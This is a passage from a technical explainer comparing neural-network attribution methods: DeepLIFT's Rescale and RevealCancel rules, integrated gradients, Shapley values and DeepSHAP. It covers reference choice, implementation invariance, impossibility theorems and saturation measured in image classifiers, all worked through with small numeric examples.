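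The problem in the two-switch network was a flat unit, which a better slope could fix. Here the output is flat in i₁ because the effects of i₁ along two paths cancel, even though the ReLU itself isn't flat. No change to the ReLU's single slope can give both inputs the credit they deserve.

### Separating what raises a unit from what lowers it

The RevealCancel rule gives such a unit two multipliers. It groups the changes that arrive at the unit by sign, so that Δz⁺ is the sum of all the positive terms wᵢΔxᵢ and Δz⁻ is the sum of all the negative ones. It then measures each group's effect on the unit's output twice, once without the other group and once with it, and takes the average:

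Δy⁺ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

The two multipliers are Δy⁺/Δz⁺ and Δy⁻/Δz⁻. Added together, Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ equal Δy, so the scores still sum correctly. (Averaging over the order of arrival makes these the Shapley values of the two groups.)

In the minimum network, i₁ adds 2 to the ReLU's input and i₂ subtracts 1. If i₁'s contribution is added first, it raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 2. If it is added after i₂'s, the input rises from −1 to 1, so the output rises from 0 to 1. The average of these two increases is 1.5.

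The negative push has no effect when it is applied first, because the ReLU is already at 0. When it is applied second, it lowers the output from 2 to 1, so its average effect is −0.5. The ReLU's change of 1 therefore splits into +1.5 from i₁ and −0.5 from i₂.

Subtracting these contributions from the direct-path contributions gives i₁ a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and i₂ a score of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues show that each input always receives half of the minimum, regardless of which input is smaller.

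In a network with several layers, each unit passes both the positive and negative parts of its change backwards. If an input xᵢ has a positive total effect wᵢΔxᵢ on the next unit, both parts of Δxᵢ count towards that unit's Δz⁺, with multiplier wᵢ to Δz⁺ and 0 to Δz⁻. If the effect is negative, the multipliers are swapped. The case Δxᵢ = 0 needs separate treatment because the input may have nonzero parts that cancel, such as +3 and −3. Multipliers of zero would satisfy summation-to-delta but would stop any credit from reaching those parts, so the rule uses 0.5wᵢ for both Δz⁺ and Δz⁻.

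Sorting by sign doesn't separate inputs that push a neuron in the same direction. In the two-switch network at (3, 1), both inputs push the ReLU down, so they share one multiplier, and RevealCancel returns 0.75 and 0.25, just as Rescale does. If we instead add the inputs one at a time, whichever comes first accounts for the whole output, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5.

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) describes where each rule approximates. Rescale explains the nonlinear function exactly, then passes the result back through the weighted sum as if the two were separate. RevealCancel splits the inputs into positive and negative contributions and explains the nonlinear function together with this split, then passes the result back linearly. Within each group, it still assigns credit in proportion to each input's contribution to the weighted sum.

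The same paper proposes splitting the inputs into two groups at their average push instead of at zero. At (3, 1) the pushes are −3 and −1 and their average is −2, so the inputs fall into different groups and each scores 0.5. In a test on one simple function, with a zero reference and 100 random inputs, this variant's scores were much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale's and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel's. The test was small, and two groups still can't separate every combination when hundreds of inputs feed one unit.

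### Noise from units that stay off

RevealCancel can also assign scores where there should be none. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(z − 5), so it outputs 0 unless z exceeds 5. Relative to a reference of z = 0, some inputs raise z by 6 and others lower it by 4. z is therefore 2, and the output stays at 0.

Rescale gives the unit a multiplier of 0/2 = 0, so no score passes back through it. The positive push alone would have raised the output to 1, but it adds 0 when the negative push is present. RevealCancel averages these two effects and gives the positive push a score of +0.5. The negative push gets −0.5. The two scores sum to 0, so checking the total would not reveal them, but both would appear on a map of the inputs.

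Whether these scores are noise depends on what the unit does. If it detects a DNA motif and a partial match leaves it off, its inputs don't affect the prediction and should score zero. In the minimum network with i₁ = 1 and i₂ = 2, the ReLU is also off, and the positive and negative contributions to it also receive +0.5 and −0.5, but here those scores correctly give each network input half of the output. A formula based on a single unit therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

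Shrikumar and colleagues choose the rule layer by layer. For DNA, they apply Rescale to the convolutional layers, where a unit that doesn't fire has probably received only noise, and RevealCancel to the fully connected layer, where the network combines motifs. The Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the inventors' own software, uses this combination by default for genomics. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues prefer RevealCancel in every layer. The choice therefore depends on a belief about what each layer does, and a user who makes it after looking at the scores risks picking whichever map looks best.

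### Logit or probability

DeepLIFT can explain a probability, but Shrikumar's team advise explaining the logit, because explaining the probability would divide a fixed amount of credit among strong inputs.

Take the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ again, with a reference of 0 for both inputs. An input of 100 scores 0.5 alone but only 0.25 beside a second input of 100, because the multiplier through the sigmoid falls from 0.5/100 to 0.5/200. (The 2017 paper says that the output with both inputs at 100 is "close to 0", a slip for 1.)

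Under Rescale, this distortion affects comparisons between examples but not within one. The sigmoid multiplies every input's score in an example by the same factor, so the inputs rank the same for the logit as for the probability. But someone who averages scores over thousands of sequences, or looks for the sequence where a motif mattered most, would underrate the motif where the network was most confident. The probability scores still correctly divide a rise from 0.5 to 1 among the inputs, if the user wants to explain that rise.

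The Kundaje Lab therefore recommends targeting the layer before the final sigmoid or softmax, or the last layer itself for a regression model with a linear output. innsight's *DeepLift*, an R implementation, also notes that users often omit the last activation.

### Credit that cancels out

When there are several classes, scoring features by their contributions to a logit can be misleading, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A feature that adds 3 to every logit scores 3 for each class, even though it doesn't change any of the probabilities.

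The remedy is to subtract the feature's average contribution over all n classes:

C′(x, cᵢ) = C(x, cᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(x, cⱼ)

The feature that adds 3 to every logit now scores 0. One that adds 4, 1 and 1 to three logits adds 2 on average, so it scores 2, −1 and −1. The correction doesn't change the difference between a feature's scores for any two classes, so it doesn't affect explanations of why the network preferred one class to another.

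Software can get the same result by adjusting the weights of the last layer. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues suggested averaging the weights from each unit feeding the softmax to the different classes, then subtracting that average from each of the unit's weights. This leaves the predictions unchanged and gives the corrected scores directly.

DNA inputs have a similar redundancy. Exactly one of the four entries at each position is 1, so adding 5 to all four weights at a position and subtracting 5 from the bias leaves the unit's output unchanged for any real sequence, but it changes the scores against an all-zero reference. Suppose a unit's weights for A, C, G and T at one position are 5, 5, 5 and 7. A T scores 7, and any other base would score 5. The 2016 paper subtracts the average weight, here 5.5, from all four weights and adds it to the bias. The T then scores 1.5, the amount by which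 its weight exceeds the average.

This adjustment is unnecessary when the reference's four entries at each position add up to 1. The 2017 experiments used the background frequencies 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 as the reference at every position. With the same weights, the four entries at a T then contribute −1.5, −1, −1 and 4.9, which add up to 1.4. The total is still 1.4 after subtracting 5.5 from every weight.

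### References and cost

Such background frequencies are one choice of reference for DNA. Another is a set of shuffled copies of the sequence, with the scores averaged over all of them. The Kundaje Lab suggests that a reference should keep the properties the user doesn't care about and scramble the ones they do. The lab also says that how to choose the best reference is an open problem.

An input that equals its reference always scores zero, because Δx is zero. This is harmless if the reference value stands for absence, but it can also hide a feature. In tests on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* found that an all-black reference gave low scores to dark parts of the image. With 1,000 random reference images, dark areas received scores where they seemed relevant. The paper judged this by looking at example images rather than by measuring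 an error rate.

Shuffled DNA has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a shuffled copy often has the original base at a given position. *Tutorial A3* in the documentation of tangermeme, a genomics software library, inserts two copies of the AP-1 motif into a random sequence and scores it with 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 shuffles. With one shuffle, several positions inside a motif score zero. As the number of shuffles rises, the two copies' scores become more similar, and each further increase changes the scores less.

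An earlier method, DeepSHAP, compared each input with a single reference, the average input. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* proves that, for exact SHAP values, the right procedure is to score the input against each reference separately and then average the scores. SHAP's DeepExplainer, a widely used descendant of DeepLIFT, follows this procedure, and its scores sum to the output minus the average output over the references.

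For one reference and one output, DeepLIFT needs two forward passes, one on the input and one on the reference, and one backward pass. Captum puts the input and its reference in the same batch, so a single forward call handles both. If a model predicts many outputs, such as the binding of hundreds of proteins, DeepLIFT needs a separate backward pass for each output the user wants to explain.

DeepLIFT repeats the computation for each reference. With 20 shuffles, the network processes 40 sequences for every one explained, because each shuffle is paired with its own copy of the original. SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example* uses 100 shuffles per sequence. RevealCancel takes more computation than Rescale because it also evaluates each unit with only the positive and only the negative part of the change in its input, and carries two multipliers backwards instead of one.

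### Max pooling, products and attention

These rules cover networks made of weighted sums and functions of one input. Many networks contain other operations, and the 2017 paper left some cases unresolved, including recurrent networks and max pooling.

Plain gradients assign all the credit from max pooling to the position with the largest value. This is correct if every pooled position has the same reference value, because the output and that position then change by the same amount. If the reference values differ, as they can with shuffled DNA, the scores may not add up to the change in output. Suppose two positions have reference values 3 and 0 and actual values 1 and 2. The maximum falls from 3 to 2, a change of −1. The second position now has the largest value, so its gradient is 1. Its value rose by 2, so its score is +2.

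In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues proposed assigning the whole change in the output to the position that holds the maximum for the actual input. The scores then add up to that change, but in this example the second position gets the −1 even though it rose, and the output fell because the first position dropped from 3 to 1. Captum assigns a rise in the maximum to the position that holds it for the actual input and a fall to the position that held it in the reference, so the first position gets the −1. SHAP's DeepExplainer also assigns the change to one of those two positions. Averaging over both orders in which the positions could change would give −1.5 to the first and +0.5 to the second. The current rule is therefore still an approximation, but it takes little compute and its scores add up to the change in the output.

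Products cause the same problem. They occur in recurrent networks, where a gate (a number between 0 and 1) multiplies a stored value, and in attention, the part of a language model that mixes information from different words. Suppose a gate opens from 0.2 to 0.9 while the value rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 2.7, a change of 2.5. The plain gradient for each factor is the other factor's current value. Multiplying each change by its gradient gives 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the gate and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for the value, which add up to 3.9 instead of 2.5.

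The 2016 paper multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor's reference and current values. The gate then gets 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and the value gets 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, for a total of 2.5. Captum splits the credit for products the same way and extends this method to the matrix multiplications in attention. When a softmax is called as a function, Captum breaks it into exponentials, a sum and a division, and has a rule for each.

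Other software implements DeepLIFT differently, so scores can vary between tools. According to Kundaje Lab, Ancona and colleagues' DeepExplain uses ordinary gradients for products, so in networks with gates or attention its scores probably won't sum to the difference between the output and its reference value. Poerner and colleagues, who compared explanation methods on language tasks, treated each gate as a fixed weight and gave all the credit to the value it multiplied. PyHealth, a library for medical data, applies Rescale to activation functions and ordinary gradients to everything else.

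DeepSHAP, DeepExplain and Captum all lack RevealCancel, which is the omission that matters most. They replace the derivative of each operation during the backward pass, which allows only one multiplier per unit. RevealCancel needs two, and it also requires splitting the preceding weighted sum into positive and negative parts. The innsight package offers both Rescale and RevealCancel. DeepLIFT scores from the more common libraries use Rescale, so published results for RevealCancel don't apply to them.

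Two programs that compute the same function can also receive different scores. If a programmer writes the minimum of i₁ = 2 and i₂ = 1 as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), Captum applies Rescale and returns (0, 1). If the programmer calls PyTorch's built-in minimum instead, Captum applies its rule for two varying inputs and returns (0.5, 0.5).

Checking the total catches some of these errors. tangermeme reports the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output, and warns the user when it is large. This is useful because the library treats any unrecognised operation as linear. The tutorial tests the check on Beluga, a network that predicts protein binding and other activity from DNA. With the normal rules, the gaps on a graphics processor were at most about 0.0005. With plain gradients instead of Rescale at every ReLU, they ranged from 1.8 to 12.1 over 20 references.

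A small gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output shows that the scores account for the whole change, but they may still credit the wrong inputs. Rescale's scores for the minimum of 2 and 1 leave no gap, since 0 + 1 = 1, yet they give the 2 no credit.

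## Integrated gradients, Shapley values and what has been proved

DeepLIFT handles flat slopes by working through a network unit by unit. Integrated gradients instead averages the ordinary gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the actual input, so the average includes slopes from before the output levelled off.

### Averaging the slope along a line

For a network F, an input x and a reference x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of input i as

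IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope of F with respect to xᵢ along the line, and multiplying it by the change in xᵢ gives the contribution of xᵢ. Gradient×input has the same form but uses only the slope at α = 1.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

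g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores, and integrating the left side gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The two are also equal for a ReLU network, provided the line crosses the network's corners only at isolated points.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

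Sundararajan's team found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to roughly the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline, and to add steps if they don't.

The two-switch network, y = min(1, i₁ + i₂), shows why the check matters. For an input of i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1 and a reference of (0, 0), the sum of the inputs is 4s at a fraction s of the way along the line from the reference, so the output stops rising at s = ¼. Both gradients are 1 before that point and 0 after it. With three steps, the gradients are taken at s = ⅓, ⅔ and 1, where they are all 0, so both scores are 0. The scores sum to 0.8 with ten steps and 0.96 with 50, while the output is 1.

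### Three quarters or a half

The exact average slope is ¼, so i₁ scores 3 × ¼ = 0.75 and i₂ scores 0.25. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores.

Shapley values divide the credit differently. Each input's share is the change in output when that input switches from its reference value to its actual value, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be switched one at a time. In this example, whichever input is switched first gets all the credit, so each input averages 0.5.

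Both sets of attributions add up to 1, but the methods make different assumptions about how the inputs change. Integrated gradients increases the inputs together in proportion, and i₁ supplies three quarters of the increase up to the point where the output stops rising. Shapley values treat each input as either absent or fully present. If i₁ were 300 instead of 3, it would score 0.997 under integrated gradients but still 0.5 under Shapley values, because either input alone would be enough to saturate the output.

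Whether proportional or equal credit is more appropriate depends on the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues trace integrated gradients to Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, a method from economics that divides the cost of a project among participants according to how much each one demands. Proportional credit makes sense there. Equal shares seem more natural for two copies of a DNA motif, where the question is whether each is present. A user can't tell from either pair of scores that one input would have been enough.

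Integrated gradients also depends on how an input is encoded. Suppose the network receives the square of i₁, which is 9, and takes the square root internally. The output stays the same for every combination of present and absent inputs, so the Shapley values stay at 0.5. But the root grows fastest at the start of the integration path, which raises the integrated gradients score of i₁ from 0.75 to about 0.91.

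Researchers disagree more sharply about the minimum of two inputs, where integrated gradients credits only the smaller input and Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan's team call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues call the all-or-nothing answer misleading, because the output needs both inputs. They have the stronger argument if the user wants to know what the output depended on. The integrated gradients answer is also fragile, since moving from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) shifts all the credit from the first input to the second, though the output is 1 at both points.

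Attribution methods also disagree outside toy networks. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most networks. The n inputs can be added in n! orders, and each order takes n runs of the network. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so even one order takes 10,000 runs.

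### What the axioms single out

Sundararajan's team argued for integrated gradients from axioms because they distrusted every empirical test they could think of. They began with a wider family called path methods. Each method integrates the gradient along a path that leads from the reference to the input without turning back, and its scores add up to the change in output for the same reason as before.

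Path methods satisfy two further axioms. Sensitivity(b), also called dummy, requires that an input that the function does not depend on scores zero. Linearity requires that if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

The straight line is the only path that gives symmetric inputs equal scores for every function. Two inputs are symmetric if swapping them never changes the function, and they should get equal scores when their values are equal in both the example and the reference. In the two-switch network at (1, 1), a path that raises i₁ first and then i₂ gives i₁ all the credit. The general proof uses the same idea. Wherever two such inputs have different values along a path, one can build a symmetric function that changes only on that stretch, and the two inputs then receive unequal credit.

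This result is weaker than it sounds, because averaging the two stepwise paths also gives each input 0.5, and averaging over all orders gives the Shapley values, which satisfy the same axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark that is hard to reconcile with their proposition that only path methods satisfy these axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. One set combines linearity, completeness, dummy and a condition called symmetric monotonicity.

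The symmetry axiom applies only to inputs with equal values, so at (3, 1) it permits both an even split and a split of 0.75 and 0.25.

### One function, two networks

The main charge against DeepLIFT rests on another axiom, implementation invariance. Two networks that produce the same output for every input should receive the same scores, however their units are wired. Gradients meet this requirement because a derivative depends only on the function. Sundararajan's team offer a pair of networks on which DeepLIFT fails it:

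f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, and there both networks output 0. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. Working through the rules gives these scores for x₁ and x₂:

| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
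| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

The outer ReLU of g explains the difference. Its input is 0 at the reference and 1 at the example, so Rescale gives it a multiplier of 1, as if it were active along the whole path. But along the straight line between those points, its input drops to −⅓ before returning to 0 at the halfway point. Rescale does not account for this dip because it compares only the endpoints. In f, the outer ReLU's input rises steadily from −1 to 1, so comparing the endpoints is enough.

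(The 2017 paper blames a chain rule that fails for large steps, but the formula it prints describes a single chain of units, where the terms cancel and the rule holds. The trouble needs a unit with several inputs.)

RevealCancel gives the same attributions for both of these networks, but it also isn't invariant in general. For inputs that are never negative, y = 1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − i₁) − i₂) computes the same function as the two-switch network. At (3, 1), both DeepLIFT rules give each input 0.5 with this wiring, which matches Shapley values, and 0.75 and 0.25 with the original, which matches integrated gradients.

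Sundararajan and colleagues worry about this because a network usually has more weights than it needs, so training can produce different weights for the same function. The scores would then depend on which weights training produced.

The main text of the DeepLIFT paper doesn't address this objection. Shrikumar and colleagues instead defend their method by noting that it needs a single backward pass and that RevealCancel credits both inputs in cases like the minimum. A defender could add that an explanation should also describe how a network computes its output, since g applies a threshold to x₁ before the comparison with x₂ and f applies it afterwards. That is a fair reply for someone studying a network's mechanism, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know how the output depends on the inputs.

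Integrated gradients is undefined for the minimum of two equal inputs when the whole integration line runs along a corner, where the gradient doesn't exist. In software that sets a ReLU's slope at 0 to 0, the attribution depends on how the programmer writes the minimum. Writing it as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) gives all the credit to i₁, while i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁) gives it all to i₂. Trained weights should rarely balance exactly enough to cause this problem.

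### When DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree

In a network with one layer of nonlinear units between weighted sums, Rescale and integrated gradients give identical attributions. As the input moves along the straight line, the weighted sum entering each unit changes at a constant rate. The unit's average slope along the line is therefore its change in output divided by its change in input, which is the Rescale multiplier. This is why both methods gave 0.75 and 0.25.

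With more layers, the sums entering later units can change nonlinearly between the reference and the input, as they did in g. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. Sarpong and Commey add that Rescale and integrated gradients converge as the input approaches the reference. This result is of little help in understanding saturation, because over a short enough distance both methods reduce to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the reference.

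Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT's Rescale rule in trained networks, using handwritten digits, small photographs, ImageNet and film reviews. For each example, they deleted 100 random sets of n features for each n and correlated the resulting change in output with the sum of the deleted features' scores. They then averaged the correlation over a thousand examples per dataset. The two methods' results were so close that the team recommended DeepLIFT as a faster approximation of integrated gradients.

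The Kundaje Lab reports the same experience and points out that DeepLIFT saves more computation as the number of references grows. With 20 references and 50 steps for each, integrated gradients needs 1,000 gradient calculations, while DeepLIFT needs 20 backward passes.

Close agreement doesn't show that either method is right. Deleting one feature at a time predicted the effect of small deletions better than either, as expected of a method that measures single deletions directly. Its correlation fell steadily as the number of deleted features grew, and Ancona's team prefer the gradient-based methods for measuring the joint effects of many features. In a very shallow network trained on film reviews, all the methods agreed because the network was close to linear. In Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a feature's effect wrong.

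The clear exception was a recurrent network whose gates multiply stored values. Ancona et al. give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 the output is 2, but their version of DeepLIFT, which uses ordinary gradients for products, attributes 2 to each input, for a total of 4. Integrated gradients attributes 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. Newer software has a separate rule for products that restores the correct total.

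### From DeepLIFT to DeepSHAP

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP, noticed that DeepLIFT's simplest rules compute Shapley values for single operations. In a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its change, regardless of the order in which the inputs change. DeepLIFT's Linear rule assigns the same amount. A function of one input has only one order, so that input receives the whole change in output, as it does under the Rescale rule. Shrikumar and colleagues accept the connection and describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values.

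DeepSHAP chains these answers through the network using DeepLIFT's multipliers and adds a rule for products based on Shapley values. The Kundaje Lab says DeepSHAP is identical to DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule for networks made of weighted sums and functions of one input, when both methods use the same reference.

Despite its name, DeepSHAP doesn't always return Shapley values. It chains together exact values for small parts of a network, which doesn't guarantee exact values for the whole. At (3, 1) in the two-switch network, for example, DeepSHAP with a zero reference returns Rescale's scores instead of the Shapley values.

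The definition also does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a marginal version, which replaces absent features with reference values, from a conditional version, which averages over the values they usually take given the features that are present. The two versions agree only if the features are independent.

Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data x₂ always equals x₁, and both average 0. When both equal 1, the marginal version gives x₁ the full credit of 1. The conditional version gives each feature 0.5, because knowing either one determines the output. The two-switch network has the same even split, but here the redundancy is in the data and the model uses only one of the features. The marginal version avoids this mistake, but it requires running the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0.

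### Black pixels on a black reference

Like DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a single reference give black pixels zero attribution when the reference is black. Integrated gradients does so because it multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − xᵢ′, which is zero for those pixels.

The lost credit can also go to another input. A skin classifier might take two pixels, a dark spot at x₁ = 0 and bright skin at x₂ = 1, and output ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The output is 1 and depends on the contrast between the pixels.

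| Reference | Score of the dark spot | Score of the skin |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

A user who chose a black reference would conclude that the network ignores the spot. The usual checks would not reveal a problem, because the scores add up to 1 in every row and the network outputs 0 for all three references.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the reference is near zero, but they don't consider that sufficient. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and it would still be a bad reference because its features would affect the attributions. They want the reference to carry no signal. They say that a black image and random noise both qualify, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

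For a network trained on small colour photographs, Kundaje Lab found that using a blurred copy of the image as the reference made the outlines of objects stand out, while a black reference gave more confusing maps, possibly because the network was also responding to colour. Features that the input shares with the reference score close to zero, so a blurred reference measures the contribution of fine detail but not of broad patches of colour that survive the blurring.

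### Backward rules that lose the class

Some methods that replace the gradient with their own rule have a worse defect, which is that their maps hardly depend on the weights of the network's later layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined a range of modified backward passes, including Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and found this defect in all of them except DeepLIFT.

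This can happen when a rule passes back only positive shares. Suppose that at every layer a unit passes 0.6 of its credit to the unit below it and 0.4 to that unit's neighbour. Credit for "cat" that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). Credit for "dog" that starts as (0, 1) converges to the same even split, so after a few layers the two maps are nearly identical, whatever the network predicted.

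Negative shares can keep the scores for different classes distinct. If each unit sends 1 downwards and −0.5 sideways, "cat" goes from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5) and then to (1.25, −1), and "dog" gives the same numbers in reverse order. DeepLIFT passes signed weights backwards, as the gradient does, so its scores depend on the class, but they can still be wrong, as the minimum network shows.

### What the scores can't predict

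Completeness also has a drawback. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear scores can do no better than guessing the direction of a feature's effect. For any rule that infers the direction from such a score, let p be the worst-case probability of being right when the answer is "raise", and q the worst-case probability when it is "lower". The theorem states that p + q is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

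The theorem assumes that at least part of the reference lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is almost always true. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way near the input and continue elsewhere as two linear pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal the slope.

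Functions of a single input show why the theorem holds. Compare f(x) = x with a function that equals 3x up to x = ½ and 2 − x beyond it. Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a reference of 0 any complete method must give x = 1 a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the first function is rising and the second is falling. The paper that proves the theorem discusses integrated gradients and SHAP, but DeepLIFT also returns 1 for both functions, so switching to it doesn't help.

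The plain gradient distinguishes them, since their slopes are 1 and −1. Bilodeau et al. prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to that feature. It can fail over a wider range.

Bilodeau's team also studied average behavior. For the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete score at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time under their conditions on the reference. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested attribution methods by moving one feature at a time up or down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

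The proposed alternative is to run the model on many altered inputs and observe how the output changes. To test whether an output depends on a single feature within a distance δ, this method samples n values of that feature in that range and checks for a change in the output larger than ε. If the output can change at a rate of at most L, the chance of catching a real dependence is at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels that might form a watermark, catching more than 90% of real dependences is estimated to take about 20,000 runs.

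The theorem shows that the inference from a score to the model's local behaviour fails. Someone who wants only to divide up the difference between two outputs can accept this and keep using the scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. That isn't quite what it states, because integrated gradients satisfies both of its axioms.

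*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the result is unsurprising because a linear explanation can't capture a model with many linear pieces. This understates the result, since the function above has only two pieces. The paper's theorems concern very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it recommends scoring groups instead of single features. That suits the two-switch network well, because at (1, 1) the pair scores 1 as a group and the score doesn't have to be split between the switches. However, the user has to find the right group first.

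### Correlated features and retrained models

Recent theory considers cases where the same data could have produced a different model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up.

The proof starts from the Rashomon property, which is that equally good models can rank the same two features in opposite orders. If two features always rise and fall together, one training run may produce a network that relies on the first and another run a network that relies on the second. A faithful ranking would differ between these networks, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, so a ranking can be faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked.

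The formal version derives 305 theorems from 16 axioms in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The computer check confirms that the theorems follow from the axioms, but it doesn't show how often real models satisfy those axioms. The result concerns differences between trained models, so it applies even to a method that explains each network perfectly. For example, a motif could fall in a ranking because the retrained network stopped using it, even if no unit saturated.

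## Saturation measured in image classifiers

One way to measure how often a trained classifier's output goes flat is to fade a photograph to black and record the output as the image darkens. Hand-built networks and proofs show how flat outputs affect attribution scores, but not how common they are in trained classifiers.

### Fading photographs to black

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, measured saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. They chose 30 photographs at random, multiplied every pixel by a factor α, and plotted the softmax score of the top class as α rose from 0 to 1. The score levelled off before α reached 1 for all 30 photographs, and at about α = 0.2 for most of them.

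Softmax squashing can account for only some of the flattening, because scores levelled off even where they ended well below 1, and the logits levelled off too. The distance between each inner layer's activations on the faded image and its activations on the original also levelled off.

The team hypothesizes that the gradients for a feature flatten only after the network has learned it well, when the input lies far from the boundary between classes. This would explain how a network this accurate can saturate even though saturated units hinder training.

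How much the output flattens depends on the network. When the same team tested a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given target, the output for 25 active molecules was flat only between α = 0.9 and α = 1.

One photograph shows how flattening can distort a saliency map. GoogLeNet labelled it "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Either the network relied on the background or the gradients were misleading. Blackening those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966. At low values of α, the gradients were much larger and highlighted the camera. These results are good evidence that the network didn't need the background, though the score would also have stayed high if the background had merely duplicated evidence in the camera.

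Sundararajan and colleagues then compared gradients with integrated gradients on more images. In 150 photographs, they blackened the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels, a tenth of the image, in 50 steps. The classifier's score fell more when integrated gradients ranked the pixels, though they cautioned that unnatural images could explain some of the drop. The second test used 100 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, all chosen because blackening the box sharply lowered the score. Integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the box in 82 of them, and the average difference was 8.4%.

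The fading experiment follows only one line through the space of images, and the output could still be steep in other directions. Some flatness along this line is desirable, because a good classifier should recognise a dim photograph.

### Large gradients on a flat stretch

The slope of the output along the line from black to the image equals the sum of the gradient×input scores. On a flat stretch, that sum is close to zero. The individual scores can still be large if they cancel, as they do in this function:

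f = min(1, 4x₁) + 3 · ReLU(x₂ − ½) − 3 · ReLU(x₃ − ½)

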